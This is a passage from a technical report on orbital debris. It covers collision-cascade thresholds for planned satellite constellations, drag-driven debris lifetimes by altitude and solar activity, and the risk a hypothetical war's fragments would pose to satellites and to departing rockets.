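The 2025 revision barely changed the thresholds, but the number of intact objects below 1,020 km had risen from just over 1,000 to more than 12,000. Lewis and Kessler found that the population was well above the unstable threshold at every altitude between 420 and 1,000 km, although their abstract gives the lower limit as 400 km. From 520 to 620 km it was at or above the runaway threshold, and from 620 to 1,000 km it was far above it. Leaving out rocket stages hardly changed the result this time, because the average satellite below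 1,020 km is now larger than the average stage.

Simulations support the formula only roughly. In 2001, Krisko, Opiela and Kessler ran NASA's EVOLVE model over 1,000 years for *The Critical Density Theory in LEO as Analyzed by EVOLVE 4.0*. When they held the number of intact objects at the then-current 2,915, the number of fragments kept growing. When they held it at three-quarters of that, the number of fragments levelled off. But when they put the simulation's own values into the formula, it gave no region of runaway growth. They judged that the two methods agreed within a factor of ten. An error of that size could easily put the band from 520 to 620 km, which is close to the threshold, on the other side of it.

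In a further run, Krisko and colleagues assumed that operators prevented all explosions and moved every rocket stage and dead satellite into an orbit from which it would fall within 25 years. More intact objects remained in orbit, about 3,500, but the debris grew much more slowly because so few of them were large rocket stages. A runaway appeared only after about 600 years, and only above 1,000 km.

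### Constellations that can steer

The 2025 thresholds assume that no satellite can steer. Lewis acknowledged in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) that this makes them too pessimistic for altitudes full of Starlink satellites. Lewis's new version of the formula, published in July, gives the largest constellation that could exist in an otherwise empty orbit without making its own debris grow.

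The calculation assumes that steering prevents 99% of the collisions a working satellite would otherwise have. Each satellite works for five years before a new one replaces it, and 1% fail and drift down under drag alone. These few failures matter a great deal because, above about 500 km, drag lowers a dead satellite far more slowly than an engine lowers a working one, so dead satellites pile up below the constellation.

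Lewis applied the formula to 16 constellations and found that nine may exceed a threshold.

| Constellation | Satellites planned | Threshold exceeded | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | 1,000,000 | Runaway | With small or large satellites |
| Cinnamon and Semaphore (E-Space) | 453,963 | Runaway | If its 10 kg satellites have no engines |
| Starcloud | 87,996 | Runaway | If its satellites have at least twice the mass and area of its first one |
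| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | Runaway | Satellite size and spacing assumed |
| Stampede (Cowboy Space) | 20,000 | Runaway | If its satellites are as large as recent Starlinks; otherwise unstable |
| Guowang (China) | 12,992 | Runaway | Standard assumptions |
| Starlink Generation 3 (SpaceX) | 100,000 | Unstable | Standard assumptions |
| OneWeb (Eutelsat) | 637 | Unstable | Standard assumptions |
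| Eutelsat Next | 528 | Unstable | Runaway if its satellites are slightly larger than OneWeb's |

The other seven, including Amazon's 7,774 internet satellites and a 15,000-satellite Starlink network for mobile phones, are below both thresholds. Much of the difference is due to altitude. OneWeb's satellites fly at about 1,200 km, where the air is extremely thin, so a few hundred are enough to exceed a threshold. For Project Sunrise, Lewis puts both thresholds at fewer than eight satellites at 1,800 km and assumes the constellation would have 300 there.

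Starmind is SpaceX's plan for a million orbiting data centres for AI. Lewis first modelled its satellites on a recent Starlink, with a mass of 575 kg and an area of 37 m². SpaceX has told the US licensing authority, the Federal Communications Commission, that each will weigh 3,000 kg and have an area of 800 m². Starmind exceeds the runaway threshold with either set of figures. But the result applies to a full constellation that SpaceX keeps replenishing, and SpaceX had not launched any of the satellites when Lewis wrote. In 2026, companies applied to the commission for more than 1.2 million satellites in new constellations, but they may not build them all.

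Several assumptions make the thresholds too generous. Lewis considers each constellation alone, without existing debris, other constellations or the rocket stages that launched it. Real steering works less well than the model assumes, and most operators successfully dispose of fewer than 99% of their satellites. The formula also spreads satellites evenly around the globe, but real constellations keep to certain latitudes. Orbital data centres are even more crowded, since they need orbits with a fixed orientation to the Sun.

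Other assumptions may make the thresholds too strict. Satellites that last eight years need fewer replacements than those that last five, and Telesat's planned constellation, Lightspeed, exceeds a threshold only if its satellites last five years. The formula assumes that every failed satellite drifts out of control, but few of the Starlink satellites that have failed lost the ability to steer or leave orbit. Operators can also keep more satellites in orbit by changing their designs, for example by steering old satellites all the way down instead of switching them off in a lower orbit and letting drag bring them down.

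These uncertainties matter most for constellations near a threshold, such as Starcloud and OneWeb. They make little difference for Starmind, which is far above the threshold. Regulators usually examine one satellite at a time and count its risk of hitting a large object as zero as long as it can steer. Lewis argues that regulators therefore miss the combined risk from thousands of satellites.

### Simulations of the next two centuries

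The formulas describe how the amount of debris will eventually change, but give little indication of when. Full simulations start from a list of real objects, with their masses, sizes and orbits. The program projects these orbits forward in time, estimates the chance of each possible collision, and draws random numbers to decide which ones happen. It then adds the fragments of each break-up and continues. Since chance plays a large part, researchers repeat the simulation many times and average the results.

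For its May 2026 report, ESA simulated the 200 years from January 2025, running each of two scenarios 100 times. In one, nobody launches anything after 2025, and old hardware stops exploding within 18 years. In the other, launches continue much as they did between 2017 and 2025, and companies build and replenish the constellations they have announced. Constellation satellites with engines avoid collisions while they are operating, and typically 90% of them leave orbit as planned. Disposal attempts succeed 70% of the time for rocket stages but only 15% of the time for other satellites.

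In simulations, the average number of objects over 10 cm in low orbit rose even with no further launches. If launches continued, the collision rate grew exponentially. ESA also calculates an index of long-term risk, based on how likely each object is to break up and how much its fragments would endanger working satellites. With continued launches, the index reached four times the level that ESA proposes as a first target for a sustainable environment.

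Inactive objects account for 96% of the index for low orbit today, and rocket stages alone for 65%. The risk is concentrated around 850 km, the altitude of the derelicts in the imagined war. Even if all launches stopped, the amount of debris would keep growing, because most of the danger comes from hardware already in orbit. For now, collisions produce less debris than explosions and other break-ups.

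The starting data are already old, and ESA revised the forecasts in its September edition. Long forecasts also depend on guesses about behaviour. A 200-year simulation has to assume something about launch traffic in 2226, even though nobody in 1926 could have predicted the traffic a century later.

### Tipping points and chance

In most of these models, steering works equally well however much debris there is. In practice, operators have limited capacity to track debris, assess close approaches and plan manoeuvres. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Averting 'Gravity'*, built a model in which this capacity becomes overloaded. The chance that a satellite fails to avoid a fragment on a collision course is:

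α(q) = α₀ + (1 − α₀) × q / (q + Q)

Here q is the number of fragments, α₀ is the failure rate when there are almost none, and Q measures the capacity to handle them. When q equals Q, the failure rate is halfway between α₀ and certainty.

With this change, the same launch rate can lead to either of two stable states, one with little debris and many working satellites, and one with much debris and few satellites. The amount of debris is finite at every launch rate, so the danger is a jump from the good state to the bad one. After a jump, the debris clears only once operators cut launches far enough below the tipping point, by 26% in an example where α₀ is 5%. Better steering, with an α₀ of 0.5%, lets operators launch 27% more before the jump, but the cut needed afterwards grows to 39%.

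If the launch rate increases slowly, the amount of debris can also stay low for some time after the rate passes the tipping point, so a low debris count does not prove that the launch rate is safe. Gopalan and Honnappa chose simple values and modelled a single altitude band, so these numbers are illustrative and do not show how close any real orbit is to a tipping point.

The models also disagree about whether a war could start a cascade. According to Kessler and colleagues, explosions and weapon tests cannot make a stable region unstable, because the long-run number of fragments depends only on the intact objects. Such events only make the region reach that number sooner. But this conclusion assumes that the number of intact objects and the collision rate per fragment stay constant. If debris can overload collision avoidance, a large enough burst of fragments could push a region from the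 good state into the bad one, where it would stay even after those fragments had fallen.

Chance can start a cascade as well. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity*, Behera, Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) modelled satellites and fragments near the point where collisions create fragments as fast as drag removes them. Near that point, a run of unlucky collisions leaves more fragments, which cause larger random swings, and these can grow into a runaway cascade even when the average trend would not produce one. The swings build up slowly, and the number of working satellites may look normal in the meantime. The model assumes for simplicity that each catastrophic collision produces only one dangerous fragment. Real break-ups produce about a hundred at once, so chance could well matter more than it does in the model.

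### The worked case

The quantities in the critical-number formula also give a rough rate of further break-ups after the war. Each dangerous fragment moves at an average of 7.5 km/s relative to the intact objects, and each intact object has a target area of about 18 m². The rate is the number of fragments times the number of intact objects, times that speed and area, divided by the volume they share.

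The war leaves 2,200 dangerous fragments at 850 km. Suppose they share a band 100 km deep with 500 intact objects, about as many as Kessler and colleagues counted between 900 and 1,000 km. In that volume, about 66 billion cubic kilometres, the fragments would shatter one intact object every 14 years. If the original derelicts were all rocket stages, which make fewer heavy fragments, the rate would be one every 30 years. Both rates are much slower than the 20 break-ups on the day of the war.

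At 550 km, the war leaves 22,400 dangerous fragments in a region much more densely packed with satellites. If 5,000 satellites remained between 500 and 600 km and none could steer, the fragments would at first shatter about eight a year, or about 17 if the satellites were as large as recent Starlinks. Steering as effective as Lewis assumes would reduce these rates a hundredfold. But the war would also leave 124,000 new trackable pieces near 550 km, and operators would need time to find and catalogue them. At first, many satellites could avoid only some of the debris, so the true rate would probably lie between the rates with no steering and with the steering Lewis assumes.

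Even if the satellites were not steered, fragments from the war itself would make up most of the new debris for several years. After that, the total would grow or shrink depending on how long the heavy fragments stayed in orbit. At 550 km, they would have to stay among the satellites for about 25 years for each break-up to cause another, or 12 years if the satellites were as large as recent Starlinks. At 850 km, where there are fewer targets, they would have to stay for about 280 years, or about 600 if the derelicts were all rocket stages.

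## Working out how long debris stays in orbit

For each break-up in the imagined war to cause another, its heavy fragments would have to stay among the satellites at 550 km for about 25 years, or among the derelicts at 850 km for about 280 years. Air drag, the only natural process that clears much debris from low orbit, determines how long they actually stay.

### How drag lowers an orbit

The atmosphere has no sharp upper edge, and a trace of air remains even at 850 km. An object that ploughs through it loses energy and sinks. For a circular orbit, the rate is:

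da/dt = −ρ × C_D × (A/m) × √(μa)

Here a is the distance from the Earth's centre, ρ is the density of the air, A/m is the object's area-to-mass ratio, and μ is the gravitational constant times the Earth's mass. C_D is the drag coefficient, which depends on shape and surface. Analysts usually set it at 2.2 for any object. *Orbital Lifetime Estimates* (Perini 1974) explains that most measurements of air density at these heights came from watching satellites sink and assuming that same value. An error in the coefficient therefore largely cancels out.

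A fragment heavy enough to shatter a satellite, with an area-to-mass ratio of 0.01 m²/kg, takes about 7 years to re-enter from 550 km when the Sun is moderately active. The air at that height has a density of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ kg/m³, according to a formula in *The Capacity of Low Earth Orbit Computed using Source-sink Modeling* (2022). At that density, the fragment at first sinks 22 metres a day, or 8 km a year. The descent speeds up because the air gets twice as dense every 40 km or so on the way down.

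At 850 km, the air density is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ kg/m³, according to tables from ECSS, the European body for space standards. The same fragment sinks by only 1.2 metres a day there, or about 450 metres a year, and takes around 220 years to come down.

### Lifetimes by altitude and size

The table below applies the same calculation to three objects in circular orbits. The satellite has a ratio of 0.01 m²/kg, which Space Academy's *Satellite Orbital Lifetimes* gives as the average for objects in orbit. The 10 cm fragment weighs 110 g and has a ratio of 0.05. The grain is a solid aluminium ball 1 mm across with a ratio of 0.56. The last column gives the satellite's lifetime if the Sun stayed at its most active or its quietest. The other two objects' lifetimes would vary in the same proportion.

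| Altitude | Satellite | 10 cm fragment | 1 mm grain | Satellite, most active to quietest Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 4 months | 4 weeks | 2 days | 2 to 10 months |
| 550 km | 7 years | 17 months | 6 weeks | 2 to 28 years |
| 700 km | 40 years | 8 years | 9 months | 8 to 400 years |
| 850 km | 220 years | 45 years | 4 years | 35 to 1,800 years |
| 1,000 km | 800 years | 160 years | 15 years | 130 to 4,500 years |
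| 1,400 km | 9,000 years | 1,800 years | 160 years | Not estimated |

The ECSS densities used here stop at 900 km, so the row for 1,000 km is an extrapolation. The row for 1,400 km relies on Kessler and Anz-Meador, who estimated that heavy fragments would take about 8,000 years to sink from there to about 1,000 km. Sunlight pushes on very light grains and distorts their orbits, which makes the grain's lifetime at high altitudes especially uncertain.

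Space Academy's rough guide gives lifetimes about three times as long: 1 year at 400 km, 100 years at 700 km and 1,000 years at 900 km. The choice of an average atmosphere can explain part of such differences. Space Academy's more detailed curves assume an upper-atmosphere temperature of 900 K, roughly the average over a solar cycle. Perini found that this average gives the wrong lifetimes, because density rises much faster than temperature, so most debris falls out of orbit in the hot years. A temperature of 955 K matched the full calculation better.

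Records of real satellites support the general pattern. On Jonathan's Space Pages, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell plots how long satellites stayed in orbit after their missions ended. Between 400 and 600 km, that time was almost always less than 25 years. At higher altitudes, it ranged from decades to centuries.

Satellites also differ a good deal from the average. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of 0.1 for the latest Starlink satellites when they tumble, because they have large solar panels for their weight. By the same calculation, a dead one at 550 km would fall in about 8 months. The paper assumes a ratio of 0.005 for rocket stages, so a stage at 850 km would stay in orbit for over 400 years.

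### The solar cycle

The Sun's activity rises and falls in a cycle of about 11 years. At its peak, the Sun gives off more extreme ultraviolet light, which heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand, so the air at any given height there becomes denser. In the ECSS tables, the air at 850 km is about forty times as dense when solar activity is very high as when it is low.

Short bursts of solar activity also matter, but mainly at low altitudes. In February 2022, a geomagnetic storm raised drag by up to 50% just after SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into a temporary orbit between 210 and 340 km. SpaceX lost 38 of them, according to *Doing Battle with the Sun* (2024).

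The date of a break-up matters for debris that would last only a few years. A fragment released at 550 km just after a solar maximum may stay up until the next one. But Perini found that the starting point in the solar cycle hardly matters for lifetimes over about 30 years, because the object goes through several cycles. The strength of future cycles is still uncertain, and it typically changes the lifetime by a factor of about 1.5.

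Petersen and colleagues tested the effect of drag by simulating the ten years after a nuclear explosion that disables nearly all working satellites. With a normal solar cycle, they expected 26 collisions, with about 3,900 new fragments over 10 cm still in orbit at the end. When they kept the air as thin as at solar minimum for the whole decade, the totals rose to 477 collisions and 97,000 fragments. Drag has never been known to stay that weak for that long in the space age, so the second simulation is a test of the model rather than a forecast.

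### Why small pieces fall first, and some go higher

The more area an object has for its mass, the faster drag slows it. If two pieces have the same shape and material, the one half as wide has a quarter of the area but an eighth of the mass, so its area-to-mass ratio is double and it falls twice as fast. This is why a millimetre-sized grain lasts only about a fiftieth as long as a satellite. Shape also matters. A solid aluminium ball 10 cm across would last nine times as long as the 110 g fragment in the table.

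The smallest pieces fall soonest and are the most numerous, so the number of fragments drops quickly after a break-up even though most of the mass is still in orbit. Forethought argues that any cascade will therefore eventually limit itself, because collisions keep breaking debris into smaller pieces that fall sooner. But that can take a very long time at altitudes where large objects stay in orbit for centuries.

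A break-up also changes the fragments' orbits. A piece thrown forwards climbs higher on the other side of the Earth and spends most of each orbit in thinner air, so it loses energy more slowly. A light fragment with a ratio of 0.1 that gains 100 m/s at 550 km would climb to about 920 km. Drag would take around six years to bring it down, compared with eight months if it had stayed in a circular orbit. A piece thrown backwards dips into denser air and falls sooner.

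A break-up pushes heavy fragments the least, so they mostly sink from the altitude of the break-up through all lower altitudes. For this reason, Kessler and Anz-Meador concluded that break-ups above a given region affect it about as much as break-ups inside it, and much more than break-ups below it.

Altitude is also why most accidental break-ups have little lasting effect. ESA counts an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, but only 1.5 a year when it accounts for how long the fragments stay in orbit.

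### A thinning upper atmosphere

Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the upper atmosphere, where it radiates heat to space. The cooled air contracts, so less of it remains at the heights where satellites fly. Air density at 400 km has fallen by about 2% per decade since the 1970s, according to *Impacts of projected climate change in the thermosphere* (Cnossen and Lewis, 2026).

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Sustainability*, William Parker, Matthew Brown and Richard Linares simulated how greenhouse gas emissions would affect the number of satellites that low orbit can hold without runaway collisions. According to MIT News' *Climate change will reduce the number of satellites that can safely orbit*, they estimated that by 2100 the capacity between 200 and 1,000 km could be 50 to 66% lower than if greenhouse gases had stayed at their 2000 levels. The Associated Press gave a range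 of one-third to 82%, depending on the emissions scenario.

The runaway threshold in Kessler and Anz-Meador's formula is proportional to air density. If capacity works the same way, a 50 to 66% loss of capacity would mean that debris lasts two to three times as long. The measured trend alone would bring a much smaller change. If density at 400 km kept falling by 2% a decade, it would be about 14% lower in 75 years, and debris there would last about a sixth longer. The forecast therefore relies on the decline speeding up as emissions continue.

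Cnossen and Lewis estimated how thinner air would affect debris, using a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario and optimistic assumptions about how much new debris people create. By 2070, thinner air led to about 8% more objects in low orbit, and the average collision rate rose from 0.22 to 0.25 a year. The density of debris increased most at around 400 km, by 30 to 35%. Debris there would still fall within months or a few years, so thinner air slows recovery at low altitudes but doesn't prevent it.

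### Geostationary and other high orbits

Above a few thousand kilometres, drag is negligible. Debris in geostationary orbit can stay there for millions of years, according to Space.com's *Space Junk*. Operators usually move old geostationary satellites into a slightly higher "graveyard" orbit, because bringing them back to Earth would take far too much fuel.

High orbits are also far emptier. The space between the ground and geostationary altitude has over 200 times the volume of low Earth orbit. Satellites in the geostationary ring travel in nearly the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they move much more slowly relative to one another than satellites in low orbit do.

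On 19 October 2024, Intelsat 33E, a communications satellite with a launch mass of 6,575 kg, broke up in geostationary orbit. In *Distribution and Evolution of the Debris Cloud*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used NASA's break-up model to estimate that the break-up produced about 4,400 fragments over 1 cm. They calculated that the fragments spread into a complete ring around the Earth within days. But for the tenth of geostationary satellites most at risk, the chance of a collision in the first 28 days was at most about one in 100 million.

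The number of fragments is uncertain because telescopes struggle to detect anything smaller than about a metre at that distance. The American military had catalogued 36 pieces by February 2026, although the tracking company ExoAnalytic had reported over 700 by December 2024. But even with a hundred times as many fragments, the risk would still be about one in a million. Debris in these orbits is close to permanent, but there is far too little of it to form a barrier.

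### The worked case

Fragments of the same size vary in weight and shape, so their lifetimes vary too. As a rough estimate, we can assume that half the fragments of each kind fall out of orbit within the lifetime calculated for their typical area-to-mass ratio, and that about two-thirds of the lifetimes are within a factor of three of that value. Pieces between 1 and 10 cm have a typical ratio of 0.25, consistent with the small debris described in *A Concept For Elimination Of Small Orbital Debris* (2011).

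This method gives reasonable results for past weapon tests. It predicts that about 83% of the trackable pieces of Fengyun-1C would still be in orbit after 19 years, but the true figure is at most 78%. For Solwind, it predicts about 5% after 12 years, compared with the 3% observed.

The table shows what would remain of the war's debris under moderate solar activity if there were no further collisions. The last column gives the number of fragments heavy enough to shatter a satellite or derelict like the one they came from.

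| Time after the war | Over 1 mm | Over 1 cm, from 550 km | Over 1 cm, from 850 km | Over 10 cm | Heavy fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 440 million | 6.4 million | 2.1 million | 166,000 | 24,600 |
| 1 year | 110 million | 830,000 | 2 million | 127,000 | 23,700 |
| 10 years | 23 million | 15,000 | 970,000 | 51,000 | 10,500 |
| 50 years | 1.3 million | 900 | 140,000 | 21,000 | 2,800 |
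| 200 years | 30,000 | About 30 | 9,000 | 4,700 | 1,200 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the satellite fragments larger than 1 cm would fall out of orbit in the first year. If the war happened at solar minimum, about 3.5 million would remain after a year instead of 830,000. The estimate leaves out pieces thrown into higher orbits, so the figures for 550 km are probably too low after the first decade. From then on, almost all the remaining debris would come from the 20 derelicts.

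Further collisions would add to these numbers. A heavy fragment at 550 km takes about 4 years to sink to 500 km. It would have to take 25 years for each break-up to cause another, on average. Even if no satellite could steer, the 200 break-ups would cause only about 33 more at 550 km, or about 70 if the satellites were as large as recent Starlinks, and those would cause fewer still.

Heavy fragments take about 90 years to sink from 850 km to 800 km. With 500 intact objects in the surrounding band, the 20 break-ups would cause about 7 more in that time. The fragments would then keep falling through other occupied bands. The descent to 600 km would take another 110 years and, if those bands were equally full of derelicts, cause about 8 more break-ups. Crossing from 600 to 500 km would take 14 years and, if 5,000 satellites there could not steer, cause about 11 more.

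The total of about 26 exceeds the original 20, so the debris could sustain itself, but only over two centuries or more. With effective steering, the last 11 would almost disappear and the total would fall to about 15. If all the derelicts were rocket stages that broke up the way exploding stages do, the total would be less than two, because their heavy fragments are scarcer and fall about four times as fast.

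A few collisions could greatly extend the time that debris remains in orbit. If the war's debris shattered one 3-tonne derelict every 14 years at 850 km, these collisions would leave about 90,000 pieces over 1 cm in orbit after 50 years, on top of the 140,000 left from the war. Petersen and colleagues also expect collisions among long-lived objects to keep making debris after the decade they simulated, possibly leading to runaway growth over centuries, though they did not run the model that far.

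### Which regions recover within a lifetime

Below about 600 km, drag removes nearly everything, including dead satellites, within a few decades. Operators increasingly use these altitudes. ESA found that 86 to 99% of satellites under 1,000 kg that ended their missions since 2020 were in orbits where drag would remove them within 25 years. Among heavier satellites, only 57% were due to leave orbit in that time.

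Between 600 and about 750 km, even heavy fragments would mostly fall within 80 years. From there to about 900 km, typical 10 cm fragments would come down within a lifetime, but dead satellites and rocket stages would stay in orbit and could still break up. Above 900 km, only the smaller debris would clear in that time, and above about 1,300 km, many millimetre-sized grains would still be in orbit after everyone alive at the time of the break-up had died. If greenhouse gases halved the density of the upper atmosphere, the limits at 750 and 900 km would drop by roughly 60 to 100 km.

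## Comparing the danger to satellites with the danger to departing rockets

Most of the imagined war's debris would clear from 550 km within a year, but much of it would stay near 850 km for decades. The harm it did would depend on how long each object spent among the fragments, which would be years for a satellite but only minutes for a departing rocket.

### The exposure formula

The same formula gives the expected number of hits on either target:

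E = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of fragments per unit volume, σ is the target's cross-section, v is its average speed relative to the fragments, and T is the time it spends among them. The flux, n × v, is the number of fragments that cross each square metre per unit time, and σ × v × T is the volume of space that the target sweeps through. The chance of avoiding every hit is e^(−E), so when E is small, the chance of at least one hit is about E.

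At a speed of 10 km/s relative to the debris, a satellite with a cross-section of 10 m² sweeps through about 3,200 cubic kilometres a year. At the same relative speed, a rocket with a cross-section of 100 m² that takes 500 seconds to cross the debris sweeps through half a cubic kilometre. Debris dense enough to hit each such satellite once a year on average would therefore hit only about one departing rocket in 6,300.

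### Hits on satellites after the war

The war would make about 8.5 million fragments over 1 cm. If they spread evenly through low Earth orbit, a 10 m² satellite would have about a 2% chance of a hit each year. But they would at first be concentrated near the altitudes of the break-ups, so the table assumes that the fragments from each altitude initially stay within 100 km of it. For comparison, the top row treats all the debris in ESA's model for February 2026 as if it were in low Earth orbit, which somewhat overstates today's average.

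| Hits a year on a 10 m² satellite | Fragments over 1 cm | Fragments over 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Today's debris, spread evenly | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| War debris, spread evenly | 0.02 | 1 |
| War debris near 550 km, at first | 0.17 | 9 |
| War debris near 850 km, at first | 0.05 | 3 |

The high rate at 550 km would soon fall as drag cleared the debris. If the fragments had the same spread of lifetimes as in the earlier estimate of the war's debris, a satellite at 550 km would take an average of about 0.07 hits in the first year and 0.08 over the first five years. At 850 km it would take about 0.22 over five years, though only a third as many fragments start there. The chance of a hit during a five-year mission would therefore be about one in twelve at 550 km and one in five at 850 km.

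Fragments over 1 mm would hit the satellite at 550 km about 1.7 times in the first year. Forethought estimates that between one in 100 and one in 10,000 of these hits would end a mission, based on a comparison of modelled debris density with the rate at which debris has disabled satellites. But the figures it compares give a range from about one in 3 to one in 3,000, so millimetre-sized fragments could cause most of the losses at 550 km or almost none.

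The number of hits also depends on the satellite's size. ESA uses 6 m² and 355 kg as typical values for working satellites in low orbit, while a recent Starlink has an area of about 37 m². A Starlink would take almost four times as many hits as the satellite in the table, but many of those hits would only make a hole in a solar panel.

### What operators can and cannot avoid

Only about one in 51 of the war's fragments over 1 cm would be large enough to track and avoid, so even perfect steering would barely reduce the number of mission-ending hits. Steering would mainly help by preventing most of the impacts that shatter a whole satellite and feed a cascade.

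Satellites already have to steer often to avoid collisions. SpaceX (2026) reported to the Federal Communications Commission that Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, a rate of 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that the fleet made more than 355,000 over a full year, over three times as many as in 2024.

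The number of avoidance manoeuvres is high partly because SpaceX is cautious. Its satellites move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual threshold in the industry is 1 in 10,000. Many of the manoeuvres also avoid other satellites rather than debris, since the ten objects that Starlinks dodged most often were all satellites. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Only about half the operators of other manoeuvring satellites shared their flight paths.

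Avoidance occasionally fails. SpaceX listed 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as planned. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were too poor or came too late. In the remaining three, an outage at Space-Track.org, the American military's data-sharing site, delayed the warning.

Hugh Lewis told Pultarova that even a successful manoeuvre leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. At 355,000 manoeuvres a year, that would mean a collision about every three years. This may be too pessimistic, because a one-in-a-million chance is still above SpaceX's threshold for manoeuvring and should prompt another manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre brought the chance down to the threshold, these encounters would cause a collision about every nine years. Both figures rely on estimated collision probabilities. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international association for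 space safety, considers such estimates highly inaccurate because no one can predict changes in air drag well. He told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel.

The war would add 124,000 trackable fragments near 550 km, about five times the number of objects now tracked in all of low Earth orbit. Even if all the objects tracked today were already at that height, Starlink satellites there would have to maneuver to avoid collisions about six times as often as they do now, which means on most days.

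### Damage so far

Debris has damaged crewed spacecraft several times without killing anyone. In 2007, a fragment about 1.6 mm across hit the space shuttle Endeavour at about 9 km/s. It made a 6 mm hole through a radiator and continued into the structure of the payload bay door, according to Sharma and Baskar (2025), in *Space Environment and Debris*. In November 2025, China delayed the return of three astronauts after finding small cracks in a window of their capsule, Shenzhou-20, which officials blamed on a suspected debris strike. The three came home in the next crew's capsule, which left that crew without a safe way back until China launched a replacement eleven days later.

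Damage to uncrewed satellites is harder to identify because nobody can inspect most of them afterwards. Tingley (2026) reported in *A dead Soviet satellite just broke apart in orbit (again)* that the satellite broke apart in October 2026, the latest of several recent break-ups. This is not good evidence of a debris strike, because the same satellite had already broken apart in March 2004 and most break-ups are explosions. According to Forethought, ESA attributes 7.6% of the break-ups of the past decade to small impacts, compared with 2.5% over the whole space age.

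Better records may come from sensors on satellites. Odin Space, a Californian company, has begun selling adhesive strips that detect vibrations from impacts, according to TechSpot's *Space debris is multiplying* (2026).

Small debris also wears satellites out. Sharma and Baskar cite a 2010 forecast that it would shorten the lives of large satellites in low orbit by about 13% over fifty years, mainly by damaging their solar panels. More recent projections, which include thousands more satellites, suggest the loss could be twice as large. In extreme cases, damage to solar panels alone could cut a satellite's useful life by 60%.

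### When replacing satellites stops paying

Operators would have to replace satellites even if there were no debris. A fleet of 11,000 satellites that each last five years needs 2,200 new ones a year. SpaceX also retires many satellites before they are likely to fail, so that fewer drift out of control.

Debris would make operators abandon an altitude once replacing satellites there cost more than the satellites earned. If a satellite has a design life of L years and mission-ending hits occur at an average rate of h per year, it works for an average of (1 − e^(−hL))/h years. The table applies this formula to a design life of five years.

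| Mission-ending hits a year | Average working life | Satellites needed, compared with no debris |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.8 years | 1.05 times |
| 0.05 | 4.4 years | 1.13 times |
| 0.17 | 3.4 years | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 1 year | 5 times |

An operator whose satellites earn twice what they cost to build and launch would break even at about 0.32 mission-ending hits a year. If only fragments over 1 cm end missions, the initial rate near 550 km after the war would be a little over half that. In that case, the war would make satellites there more expensive for a year or two, but profitable operators could keep replacing them. Operators with thin margins, or with a few costly satellites near 850 km, might well give up.

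This calculation covers one operator at a time and holds the amount of debris fixed. But each new satellite is another target, and if it is hit, its fragments endanger other operators' satellites. Gopalan and Honnappa modeled overloaded collision avoidance and found that launching more satellites can reduce the number that complete their missions. Replacing satellites can therefore remain worthwhile for each company after it has stopped being worthwhile for the companies as a group. Under certain conditions, the launch policy that completes the most missions in their model is to stop launching whenever the number of fragments passes a set limit.

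### Crossing the debris in eight minutes

Forethought assumes that a departing rocket has a cross-section of 100 m² and takes 500 seconds to climb from 250 km to 1,250 km, the heights between which most satellites and debris orbit. The time is realistic, since a spacecraft that leaves a 200 km orbit at escape speed also takes about 500 seconds to reach 1,250 km. The area is less certain because some rockets are much larger. The upper stage of SpaceX's Starship, about 9 m wide and 50 m long, presents about 450 m² from the side and would take 4.5 times as many hits.

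If the war's 8.5 million fragments over 1 cm spread evenly up to 2,000 km, they would hit the 100 m² rocket about 3 times in a million crossings. This estimate is a little low, because the fragments all start in the lower part of low Earth orbit, where the rocket spends its eight minutes. Placing them all there gives about 7 hits in a million crossings, or one in 145,000. Crowding the fragments into a narrow band would not change the rocket's risk, because it would meet denser debris but leave it sooner.

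Fragments over 1 mm would hit the rocket in about one crossing in 2,800. A few in every hundred orbital launches worldwide fail for ordinary reasons, such as engine faults. At a failure rate of 3%, ordinary faults would destroy about 80 times as many rockets as the war's debris, even if every hit by a fragment over 1 mm were fatal. ESA counted just over 300 launches in 2025. At that launch rate, if every rocket crossed the war's debris, fragments over 1 cm would destroy about one rocket every 500 years.

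A much larger disaster would endanger satellites far more than departing rockets. If every satellite and rocket stage in low Earth orbit shattered at once, they would produce at most about 475 million fragments over 1 cm, according to NASA's formula. These fragments would hit a 10 m² satellite about once a year on average, and far more often at crowded altitudes, so few operators could afford to stay. They would hit a departing rocket on only about one crossing in 2,600. Fragments over 1 mm would hit about one rocket in 50, which is close to the ordinary failure rate. If satellites make three times as many fragments as the formula predicts, the risk to a rocket rises to about one in 900 for fragments over 1 cm and one in 17 for those over 1 mm.

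### Forethought's extreme cascade

Forethought bases its estimate of today's risk to a departing rocket on the rate at which debris ends satellite missions, which it puts at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 per satellite per year. It assumes an average satellite cross-section of 1 m², calculates the flux of mission-ending debris, and applies the exposure formula to the rocket, which gives one loss in two million launches. Using ESA's average cross-section of 6 m² instead gives one in 12 million. Counting hits by fragments over 1 cm in ESA's debris model raises the estimate, to at most about one in 800,000.

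Forethought then imagines a cascade that breaks up 45,000 tonnes of satellites, the mass launched in 30 years at 3,000 half-tonne satellites a year. It concludes that debris would become 100 to 1,000 times as dangerous as it is today, but it mistakenly uses its estimated collision rate for all 650 tonnes of existing fragments as the rate for each tonne. If the danger is proportional to the mass of debris, as Forethought assumes, 45,000 tonnes would be only about 70 times as dangerous as 650 tonnes.

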